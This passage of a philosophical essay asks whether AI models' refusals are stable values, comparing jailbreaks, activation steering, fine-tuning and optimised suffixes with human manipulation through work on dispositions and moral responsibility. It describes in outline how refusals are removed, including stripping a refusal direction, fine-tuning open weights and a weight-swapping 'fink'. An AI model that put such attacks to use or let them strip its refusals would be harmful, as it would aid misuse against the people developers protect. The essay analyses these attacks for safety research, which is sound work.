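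Surgery is a partial human counterpart to reversing a change in a model, though the schoolteacher still had a conviction and a family who remembered what he had done. Copying a change from one model to another has almost no human counterpart. Cortese and colleagues describe a way to work out one person's target pattern from other people's brain scans, which spares that person some of the preparation. But each person still has to go through the training, and nobody can transfer the finished preference.

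Researchers also cannot restart an experiment from an identical copy of a person. Hossain and colleagues compared 40 settings of each attack, but a researcher comparing 40 versions of neurofeedback would need 40 different people, or one person who had already been through the earlier versions.

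## Whether a value changed from inside was an unstable value

A few rounds of retraining can make a model answer requests it used to refuse, and a brain tumour can lead a schoolteacher to commit crimes. We can't tell from the changed behaviour alone whether the earlier value was weak or was strong until something removed it. Philosophers have spent decades on a simpler version of this problem, which concerns fragile objects that don't break when struck.

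### Fragile things that survive a blow

A value is a kind of disposition, and so is fragility. The obvious definition of a disposition is:

*x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* if it underwent *s*.

If this were right, answering a single harmful request would prove that a model had not been disposed to refuse it, whatever an attacker had done to the model beforehand.

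C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexample is an electro-fink, an imagined device that makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it wouldn't conduct a current if something did. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) adds a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is physically identical to fragile glasses from the same production line, so it must be fragile too, although it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish, because the event that would test it also removes it.

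Packing a glass in foam, by contrast, leaves it as fragile as before and only blocks the process that leads from a blow to a break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this a mask. Alexander Bird, who used such cases against Lewis in 1998, calls it an antidote, after the drugs that let someone survive a poison without changing the poison itself. His *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004) illustrates the difference with an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. His irascibility is finkish if he quickly takes a drug that makes him placid when he feels provoked, but masked if he bites his tongue, since he is still irascible.

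Lewis repaired the definition by adding a causal basis, a property *B* of the object itself. A glass is fragile if it has some *B* such that, if it were struck and kept *B* for long enough, the blow and *B* would together cause it to break. This solves the sorcerer case, because the spell removes *B*, but not obviously the foam case, because a packed glass keeps *B* and still doesn't break.

An object's disposition must have its basis in the object itself. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition to hurt Willie's attackers belongs to the brother. Similarly, if a separate filter blocks harmful requests before they reach a hosted model, the refusals are no evidence about the model's own values.

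### Masked by steering, removed by fine-tuning

A model's disposition to refuse is based in its weights, which activation steering doesn't change. Lewis points out that dispositions often take time to work. When a fragile object is struck, for example, tiny cracks form first, and something may stop them from spreading. Steering acts at a similar point, after the request has arrived and before the reply is complete, so it is most naturally seen as a mask. A steered model that complies may still have whatever value it had before.

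Fine-tuning changes the basis of a model's disposition to refuse, usually before anyone makes the harmful request. It is therefore neither a mask, which leaves the basis intact, nor a fink, which changes the basis when the request arrives. It is more like annealing, in which glass-blowers heat a new joint to make it less fragile. The amount of heat this took doesn't tell us how fragile the joint was. Similarly, a model that loses its refusals after a few updates may have refused reliably until then.

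Someone who runs an open-weight model could build a real fink by writing a program that checks incoming requests and loads retrained weights whenever one is harmful. An inspector who examined the stored model would find it disposed to refuse harmful requests, but the system would never refuse one.

Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a disposition has been masked or removed. An attacker can remove a refusal direction while the model runs, or write the same change permanently into its weights. The model's replies may be identical either way, but on Lewis's account the first method masks the disposition to refuse and the second removes it.

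### Two readings of an optimised suffix

An optimised suffix is harder to classify, because it leaves the weights unchanged and reaches the model through its ordinary input.

On one reading, the suffix masks the model's disposition to refuse harmful requests by interfering with the process that would produce the refusal. A human parallel makes this reading attractive. *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, an essay by someone who searched for such inputs, includes a thought experiment in which an uninterpretable picture on a sheet of A4 could make the reader rob a bank. If a man robbed a bank after seeing the picture, most people would think that something had happened to him, not that he had never been honest.

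Zhao and colleagues' experiments give this reading some support. A model's activations sometimes still marked a request as harmful even when a suffix had weakened the refusal. In those cases the process leading to a refusal seems to have begun and then failed, as a blow fails to do damage when foam absorbs it.

The other reading treats the suffix as part of the stimulus. The model is disposed to refuse a harmful request without the suffix and to answer the same request with it, so nothing has blocked its dispositions. On this view the comparison with foam is misleading, because foam protects any glass, whereas a suffix works only because of how a particular model's weights respond to it, which makes the weakness part of the model.

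Philosophers disagree about cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sungho Choi imagines an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass but also has a property of its own that would remove that microstructure if anything struck the object. Choi says the object isn't fragile, though several others reject his argument. Lewis accepts that an object can have two opposite dispositions at once, provided that one of them is finkish.

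Both readings can be taken too far. If every failure is attributed to a mask, no failure could count against the claim that a model is disposed to refuse. Listing the exceptions in advance won't help much because, as Bird points out, nobody could know all the antidotes to a poison. But if every input counts as a fair test, a single successful attack string shows that a model lacks the value, and perhaps no human would pass such a test either.

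Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, offer a way between the two. They discuss objects with an Achilles' heel, such as a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains that on their account an object is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone drops it. By that standard, the block isn't fragile.

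Suppose we apply this to a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

possible suffixes. Even if 10⁸⁰ of them made the model comply, a random suffix would succeed only once in 10¹⁴ tries, so by simple counting the model is firmly disposed to refuse. But the result depends on how much each case counts. If cases count according to how often attackers send them, working suffixes make up a much larger share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that setting a standard for comparing such proportions looks like a tremendous task.

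So the model can have a real disposition to refuse and still have a weakness that matters a great deal to anyone who has to defend it. The man in the bank example may be honest, but no bank should employ him if copies of the picture were easy to get.

Counting cases also helps when someone retries the same prompt. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking each time someone drops it. We can't say that the object *would* break on any particular drop, but it is obviously fragile. Likewise, a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 is disposed to refuse.

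### Values implanted overnight

In some stories about mind control, a villain takes over a character's movements while the character looks on in horror. The character's values are intact, but the controlled behavior hides them. Philosophers writing about moral responsibility tell a different kind of story, in which the values themselves change.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become like that. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she isn't responsible for what she does. Mele argues that someone isn't responsible for an action if four conditions hold:

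1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, for which the person wasn't responsible and to which they didn't consent, radically changed the values and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, the person either couldn't bring themselves to act otherwise, or could do so only because of implanted values that were radically unlike the old ones.

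Harry Frankfurt, whom Mele quotes, holds that if someone wants to do something and is wholeheartedly behind that desire, they are responsible for doing it, however they came to be that way. Frankfurt would therefore hold the new killer responsible.

They disagree about who is responsible for the new actions. Neither side has to claim that the woman's kindness was shallow. Frankfurt can blame her for a murder and still accept that she was as kind as anyone alive the day before. On either view, losing a value to an operation like this is poor evidence that the person held it weakly.

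Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a more radical conclusion. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make him responsible in one and not the other, so it would follow that he isn't responsible in the fourth either. Some opponents argue in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that ordinary people are responsible and working back through the cases.

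If Pereboom is right that there is no break in the series, an implanted value doesn't differ in kind from one a person's parents taught them. It would then be hard to dismiss the implanted value as the product of mere manipulation while treating values from upbringing as the person's own.

### Whether the attack engages judgement

One reply to Pereboom, which goes back to Mele's work in the 1990s, is that overnight manipulation bypasses a person's capacities to assess their values critically and to keep or drop them. Parents can also shape a child in ways the child can't assess, but most children grow up able to question what their parents taught them, and many reject some of it. The woman who wakes up as a killer had no chance to question her new values. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, philosophers who think that nobody is free in a determined world say we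 are responding to her lack of ultimate control over her actions, while many of their opponents say we are responding to damage to her psychological capacities.

An unreadable suffix looks like a clear case of bypassing, since it gives the model no reason to comply. Steering and fine-tuning don't give it reasons either.

Persuasive prompts are more varied. If a user pretends to be a doctor and the model believes it, the attack has engaged the model's judgement but given it a false premise. The model's values needn't have changed, just as a pharmacist who accepts a forged prescription hasn't stopped caring about patients. If a user persuades a model that preventing harm doesn't matter, the value gave way to an argument that didn't bypass the model's judgement. A readable prompt that stops working when paraphrased bypasses judgement as much as a string of word fragments does.

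Saying that an attack bypassed a model's judgement also assumes that the model has judgement to bypass. If its refusal depends only on the first few words of its reply, an attack that changes those words hasn't evaded any deeper judgement. Someone who wants to excuse the failure therefore needs evidence that the model can assess reasons for and against helping, for example that it refuses disguised harmful requests and accepts harmless ones that sound alarming.

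Bypassing someone's judgement also doesn't always make a change seem foreign. Mele imagines Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. The surgery bypassed his judgement as thoroughly as in the killer's case, but it left most of his values unchanged. Bypassing seems to matter most when it reverses what someone cares about.

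### Who or what lost the value

The woman in Mele's story presumably has one body and one life, before and after the operation. It is less obvious what stays the same when someone fine-tunes a model, because "the model" can refer to several things:

| Meaning of "the model" | What fine-tuning does | Whether something has lost a value |
|---|---|---|
| One exact set of weights | Produces another set, while a saved original stays the same | No; the new set never had the value |
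| One running conversation | Usually nothing, because retraining happens between conversations | No |
| The character that users meet | May alter it slightly or replace it | Yes, if enough of the character remains |

If the model is a set of weights, an attacker who retrains a copy takes nothing away from the original. Mele raises a similar puzzle with the "minuteling", a cloned human body that receives a copy of someone's complete psychological profile and lives for at most a minute. He believes the minuteling and the original are different persons, but he allows for the view that they are one person in two places. If the model is instead a single conversation, the result is also odd, because a running conversation can be steered but hardly ever fine-tuned.

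The character is closest to what people usually mean when they say a model has values, but characters don't have sharp boundaries. A model still seems to be the same character after learning to summarise legal documents, but it may not if training on insecure code has led it to praise the enslavement of humanity.

People make similar judgements about each other. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses or partners, who knew someone with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS served as a comparison because it mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and how often the patient seemed like a stranger, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time).

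| Disease | Respondents | Same person underneath | Seems like a stranger | Daily life impaired (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.81 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so severity doesn't explain the differences. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed on its own. A difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language problems had a much smaller effect, at 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

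The result about memory is less secure than the result about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. It wasn't statistically significant, but with 114 respondents a moderate effect would be easy to miss. The same person rated both the patient's morals and identity, so general distress could have influenced both ratings. Even for frontotemporal dementia, the average answer was in the middle of the scale, so these families hadn't simply concluded that the person they knew was gone.

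If people judge models in the same way, they should see a model with reversed values as largely a different character, even if its knowledge is intact. If we called the original character's values stable because it no longer exists and so never changed its mind, we would have to call human values stable by definition too. Whenever somebody became cruel, we could say that a cruel person had replaced a kind one. Identity therefore has to come in degrees, as the families' answers suggest, if it is to make sense to ask how stable a value is.

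### If training put the value there

A more direct objection to treating an attacker's edit as foreign is that the model's original values also came from gradients. The developer adjusted the weights without having the model assess anything, and the attacker later did the same with the same update rule. If the attacker's training bypassed the model's judgement, then the developer's did too, and the model's refusals would be no more its own than the compliance that replaced them.

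Mele's story of Athena suggests the best reply. Athena magically comes into existence as an adult who already has beliefs, desires and values. She had no chance to choose them, but she can drop any that she comes to reject. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason why her starting values can't be her own. His four conditions rule out histories in which manipulation reverses values that a person already has. They don't require the person to have built up those values through earlier choices. Athena has no history of either kind, so giving her values didn't override any earlier ones, but reversing them overnight would override the values she now has.

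On this reply, the developer and the attacker use the same method, but the developer gives values to something that had none, while the attacker overrides values that are already there. Human upbringing seems to work similarly. A toddler can't assess the reasons for being kind, but few people would count a brain injury that later makes her cruel as part of her upbringing.

The comparison with Athena is imperfect, because a model can't drop a value by deciding to. It can criticise its own values in a conversation, but its weights stay the same until somebody retrains it.

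Pretraining also gives a model tendencies before safety training begins, and Ji and colleagues found that models drift back towards them under further training. Someone could argue that these tendencies are the model's original values and that the developer was the first to override them. But a pretrained model can write as a consultant, a ghost or a villain, and these characters want incompatible things, so there may be no single set of values for safety training to reverse. This reply would fail for a model that came out of pretraining with settled aims of its own.

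Mele's second condition is the hardest to apply to a model. It requires the person to have been responsible for the values they lost, as the kind woman was after years of effort. A model whose developer trained it to refuse did nothing comparable, so the four conditions don't excuse it as they stand. A defender could drop the second condition and say only that the attacker reversed existing values, but that is true of every successful attack on a value, including a persuasive conversation, so it can't by itself show that the value was stable.

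## Comparing value stability when the attackers differ

We can ask how hard it was to make a model lose a value, whether or not the model has an excuse for losing it. To compare models with people, we need a measure of stability for each kind of attacker.

### A definition that includes the attacker

For a given agent, value, kind of intervention and budget, let

reversal risk = the greatest chance of reversing the value that any attack of that kind can achieve within the budget.

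The lower the risk that an attacker reverses a value, the more stable the value is against that attacker. Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a reversal, such as the agent still taking bribes a month later. Otherwise a lapse that the agent regrets the next day will count the same as a lasting change of values.

A bigger budget can't lower the reversal risk, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. Experiments can only give a lower bound on this risk. For attacks on a system's internals, that bound is probably much tighter for models than for people, because researchers can run as many attacks on a model as their resources allow.

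In this example with invented numbers, agents A and B both want to keep a secret. A has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away in every conversation, whatever happened before. B starts at 5 per cent, but each failed attempt that B remembers makes B warier and halves the chance.

| Attack (all figures invented) | Reversal risk for A | Reversal risk for B |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 2% | 5% |
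| 100 conversations, memory intact | 87% | 10% |
| 100 conversations, memory wiped each time | 87% | 99.4% |
| Internal edit | 95% | 40% |

A's 87 per cent is the risk over 100 attempts that each have a 2 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With B's memory intact, the chance that an attack succeeds halves each time (5 per cent, 2.5, 1.25 and so on), so the total risk stays at about 10 per cent however long the attacker continues. Without its memory, B faces the same 5 per cent chance every time, and its risk over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

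The more stable agent changes with every row. Comparing a model that anyone can reset with a person who remembers amounts to taking A's figure from the third row and B's from the second, which gives 87 against 10. Under matched access, both agents' attackers have the same kinds of intervention and comparable budgets, so the comparison has to use figures from the same row.

### Computing time and surgery

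Comparing attacks within a row doesn't help much if their budgets aren't comparable, and it is hard to say how much computing time equals one brain surgery. Money is a common unit, but prices depend on wages, laws and technology. An attack can therefore become cheaper without the targeted values becoming less stable, as when a clinic halves the price of an implant.

The number of targets matters too:

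cost per target = development cost / number of targets + cost of each use.

Suppose it costs £100,000 to find a string that works on a model and 1p to use it, while an operation costs £50,000 per patient. (These figures are also invented.) The operation is cheaper for a single target. For a million targets, the string costs 11p per target and the operation still costs £50,000.

One cautious approach is to call A more stable than B only if A's reversal risk is lower for every kind of intervention and every budget. This avoids having to decide how much computing time equals how much surgery, but it doesn't produce a ranking in the invented table. It would rarely rank models against people either, because fine-tuning has no close human counterpart and nobody could fill in that row for a person. A single exotic attack can also prevent a ranking that is otherwise clear.

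A security engineer might prefer to know the minimum resources an attacker needs to bring the reversal risk to, say, 50 per cent. That figure is useful for deciding whom to trust with a secret, but it depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. Skulls, laws against assault and the scarcity of neurosurgeons all make a person harder to attack, just as a locked server room makes a model harder to attack.

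Researchers could also scale an internal change to the agent's own natural variation, as they did when they measured the responses of a monkey's neurons in standard deviations:

scaled threshold = smallest change that reverses the value / standard deviation of ordinary activity.

If it takes a change of 6 units to reverse a value in either a person or a model, but the person's activity normally varies by 1 unit and the model's by 3, the person's threshold is 6 times normal variation and the model's is 2 times. However, it is hard to decide what counts as normal activity. A model that writes villains for novelists all day will vary more than an identical copy that summarises contracts, so it will look more fragile although its weights are the same. A finished model's weights don't vary at all, so a change in weights can't be scaled this way.

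The most useful remedy is probably to count only attacks that leave the agent's other abilities largely intact, as Hossain and colleagues did for fine-tuning. The same restriction makes sense for people. It would exclude anaesthesia, which stops people from acting on their values but also from doing anything else. Tests for people and models would still differ, and a knowledge test can miss a loss of judgement. The restriction also slightly changes the question, from how hard a value is to remove to how hard it is to remove without much damage to other abilities.

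### An honest accountant in software

A thought experiment can match attackers' access more closely than any real study. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain in software. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) calls a human mind moved to a computer a mind upload, and says that how easily minds can be modified would strongly influence how quickly digital minds could exploit their advantages.

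Suppose an accountant would refuse a certain bribe 999 times in 1,000, and her emulation would do the same. An attacker who obtains the emulation's file can offer the bribe to 10,000 fresh copies. If each offer is independent, at least one copy will almost certainly accept, even though the emulation is as honest as she is. The same is true of a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how people might test an emulation's trustworthiness and loyalties by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software directly. An attacker could use the same tests to find out how to corrupt the emulation.

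Shulman also imagines people altering emulations to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, in the hope of making them more productive. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the experimenters could delete the failures and keep the occasional success. If one alteration in 10,000 made the accountant dishonest and left her otherwise well, an attacker who tried 10,000 at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. No surgeon could work like this. (If emulations are conscious, nobody should.)

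Gradient attacks would take more work. A simulated neuron that either fires or stays silent has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would have to replace the step with a smooth curve. The attacker would also need a score to optimize. For a chat model, the first few words of a reply are enough to compute one, but honesty has to be judged over months and in many kinds of situation.

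Suppose the attacker solves both problems and can compute how fast the score for honesty changes with every simulated connection. This still doesn't settle whether anyone could remove her honesty alone. Let *g* be the gradient of honesty and *h* the gradient of an ability that the attacker wants to keep, such as arithmetic. A small edit leaves arithmetic unchanged only if it is at right angles to *h*. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the most that such an edit of size ε can lower honesty by is

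ε‖*g*‖ sin θ.

If *g* and *h* are at right angles, sin θ is 1 and the attacker can preserve her arithmetic without making the edit any larger. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, sin θ is about 0.14, so the edit has to be about seven times as large to have the same effect. If they point in exactly the same direction, no small edit can change her honesty without also changing her arithmetic.

The accountant's honesty may depend on her memory, her fear of prison, her ability to imagine a client's distress and her sense of who she is. Nobody knows how much these overlap in a human brain. It can also be hard to change one trait of a language model without changing others. Training on insecure code, for example, can change much more than how a model writes code.

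The attacker who has the file can do everything that someone talking to the accountant could do, and more, so her reversal risk is at least as high as before, though we can only guess how much higher. Yet her character is the same. Someone who compared her record in software with her record at the office might wrongly conclude that she had become less honest.

The essay *Human Minds are Fragile* guesses that it would be a lot higher. It argues that very little physical change is enough to transform people's moral intuitions, and cites LSD, magnetic interference with the amygdala and damage to the prefrontal cortex. One commenter objected that even if many serial killers have damaged amygdalas, it doesn't follow that most people with damaged amygdalas become serial killers. Another agreed that damage to certain brain networks can have extreme consequences, but said that brains are "not so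 predictably fragile". Predictability matters because an attacker who wants a particular change needs to predict what an edit will do. With unlimited copies, though, the attacker could replace some of that prediction with trial and error.

The essay also suggests that a slightly wrong description of a brain might not behave like the original. If so, the thought experiment avoids a real difficulty by assuming a perfect emulation.

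A mind that runs as software can also be easier to defend. Shulman points out that an organisation could make any number of copies from one saved emulation, all with the same motives, and that each copy could consent to deletion after a limited time, before experience had changed its values. An emulated accountant restarted from the same file every morning might be more stable than any living accountant, depending on who controls the file.

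Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, likewise connect the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They argue that developing the technology openly would make it safer if defenders can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness because some arguments suggest security is achievable. They are concerned with catastrophes and geopolitical instability, but the same balance would affect how long an emulated person could keep her values.

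### Whether access explains the gap

The accountant example shows that unequal access could make models look less stable than people even if they weren't. If unequal access explains the whole difference, the difference should disappear when attackers can only talk to the model or person.

When the target is an organisation, the ability to retry distinguishes attacks on models from attacks on people less than it seems to. Someone who wants a company's password doesn't need to reset an employee's memory, because they can try another employee. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving the password away, an attacker who tries them all has a 99.996 per cent chance of getting it from at least one. Fraudsters who send the same email to a whole workforce have nearly the same advantage as someone who keeps opening new conversations with a model.

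But results from many people don't show what resets would do to one person. Suppose 5 per cent of employees fall for a fraudulent phone call. The same 5 per cent might fall for it every time and the rest never, or everyone might have a 5 per cent chance each time. With 100 resets per person, the caller would succeed at least once with 5 per cent of people in the first case and 99.4 per cent in the second. Calling each person once can't distinguish the two cases, and calling again isn't equivalent to a reset because people will remember the first call.

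A fairer test would give people and models the same request, role and background information, and count only first attempts. People would have to answer without consulting a colleague or taking time to reconsider, unless the models got equivalent opportunities. If people still resisted much more often, access couldn't fully explain the difference.

Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* gives a reason to expect that they would. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. He argues that the most effective jailbreaks exploit such conflicts, for instance by emphasising the harm a refusal would do to someone.

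Con artists do the same to people. A caller who claims to be a colleague locked out of an important file just before a deadline sets an employee's duty to help against her duty to protect the company's data. She may give in, but she can also stop and consider what would happen if the caller were lying, and whether there is a safer way to help. Millière draws on W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that carries some weight and what a person ought to do once everything has been weighed. For example, keeping a promise matters, but preventing a serious accident matters more. On Millière's account, an ordinary language model never does this weighing, and its reply depends on which of its trained dispositions the wording activates most strongly.

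Models that reason before answering offer a test of this account. Millière tried several attacks on DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning is visible to the user. The reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model complied anyway. On a benchmark of jailbreaks, OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, but it still failed against 28 per cent of attacks. In a public contest, however, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. Both reasoning models are old now, and Millière considers training models to reason specifically about safety rules promising.

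His evidence about people is weaker, because he tested no people himself and relies on research in psychology and on fraud. According to that research, people often fail to deliberate when rushed, overworked or upset. An experiment could test whether deliberation is what protects people by giving some of them only ten seconds to answer. If it is, they should do much worse than those who can take their time. If they do just as well, their protection must come from something else, such as a general suspicion of strangers.

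### What failures in conversation show

Even if people resist ordinary manipulation better than models do, that would not establish whether a model that gives in has the wrong values.

Some people who expect AI to be hard to align argue that models have learned something narrower than the rule against helping someone cause obvious and serious harm. The rule is simple, the text that models learn from is full of it, and developers have reinforced it for years. Yet some models have answered plainly dangerous requests after users changed the language or the tense, which would hardly fool a person who understood the rule. What the models learned therefore seems to match the rule only in cases similar to those seen in training.

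Some jailbreaks may only deceive the model, as a forged prescription deceives a pharmacist, and in those cases its fault is gullibility. But translating a request into another language doesn't deceive the model, and in some jailbreaks the model complies even though its activations still represent the request as harmful.

Others say that values belong to the characters a model can play, so a jailbreak that makes the model play a villain doesn't change the assistant's values. This may well be true of some jailbreaks, but it doesn't help developers much, because the model they release can play both characters.

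One could also object that almost any system has an input that defeats it. A safe opens for anyone who enters the right combination, so its security depends on how hard the combination is to find. This fits the definition of reversal risk, and it makes simple tricks more damaging evidence than optimised suffixes, because they succeed with very little effort. Whatever we decide about gradients and edits, failures under simple tricks count against the stability of a model's values. How much they count against models relative to people depends on how people would do in the fairer test.

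Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that if a model's bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence that alignment is hard, its good behaviour in other unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is easier. A commenter replied that pessimists already expected models to behave well at this stage, so good behaviour is weak evidence. That is a fair point about any one refusal, but it also means that pessimists need to say what they would have expected to see if alignment were easy.

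### Whether a clean edit shows a shallow value

If a value is connected to an agent's beliefs, feelings and plans, removing it should disturb them. A value that someone can remove without side effects might therefore have had few connections. Refusals that depend on a single direction in a model's activations seem to fit this pattern. Millière also calls current safety training shallow, partly because it leaves unwanted abilities in place.

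The strength of this evidence depends on how often an attacker could remove deep values just as cleanly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clean edits are possible for 90 per cent of shallow values and 60 per cent of deep ones. Someone who was undecided about a value and then saw a clean edit should now think it shallow with a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

If an attacker with direct access to a person's mind could cleanly edit only 5 per cent of their deep values, about 95 per cent would resist such edits. Nobody knows the real figure, because nobody has had this kind of access to a person. Researchers could start by training models in which a disposition clearly affects planning, predictions and advice to others, and then testing how cleanly they can remove it.

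Suppose an attacker found a small edit that made the accountant accept bribes and changed nothing else. If she had given up promotions to stay honest and raised her children to be honest, few people would conclude that her honesty had always been superficial. We would judge its depth mainly by how much of her life it had influenced. If we judge models the same way, such an edit is weaker evidence that a model's values are superficial than a refusal that disappears when someone changes the first few words of the reply.

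### The attackers a model really meets

A developer who is deciding whether to release a model may care less about whether its values are deep than about how much harm attackers will do. This depends on the access they actually have:

expected successes = sum over all kinds of access of (number of attackers × reversal risk for that access).

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding through conversation. If the model is hosted, the developer should expect 20 successes. If the developer publishes the weights and 100 of these people know how to fine-tune away its refusals, the expected number rises to

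100 × 100% + 900 × 2% = 118.

For this decision, white-box attacks hardly matter while a model's weights are secure, but they account for most of the risk once anyone can download those same weights.

Carlsmith defends a similar standard for a different danger, that AI systems might seek power on their own. He argues that their motives needn't be exactly right, or even human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the systems actually encounter. He compares these systems to image classifiers, which can still be reliable enough for practical use even though they misclassify adversarial pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

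Human attackers make this standard harder to meet because they choose the inputs. Carlsmith imagines Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty and agree in almost all everyday cases but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical ones. The disagreement may never matter, but it does if somebody searches for those cases and presents them to Bob.

Carlsmith also suggests that recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image, since only the second task optimises the concept itself. Rejecting a dangerous action is more like recognising a cat, which is one reason he thinks imperfect motives could be good enough. But an attacker with access to the model's gradients searches for the input that most strongly favours a harmful reply. This puts the model's refusals under the kind of optimisation pressure he hopes safe motives can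 avoid.

The results of such a search would be easier to interpret if we had human results to compare them with. Carlsmith says it is unclear what gradient methods would find if someone could apply them to people, or how human-like the results would seem. He raises a similar problem for the claim that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world, because the usual arguments for it also seem to apply to small differences between people's values. He notes one possible answer, which is that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

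Access can also change after a developer has made a decision, for example if thieves copy the weights of a hosted model. An estimate based on today's attackers should therefore include some chance of a leak. If a theft would also lead to the 118 successes in the example, a 10 per cent chance of theft raises the hosted model's expected total from 20 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 118, or about 30.
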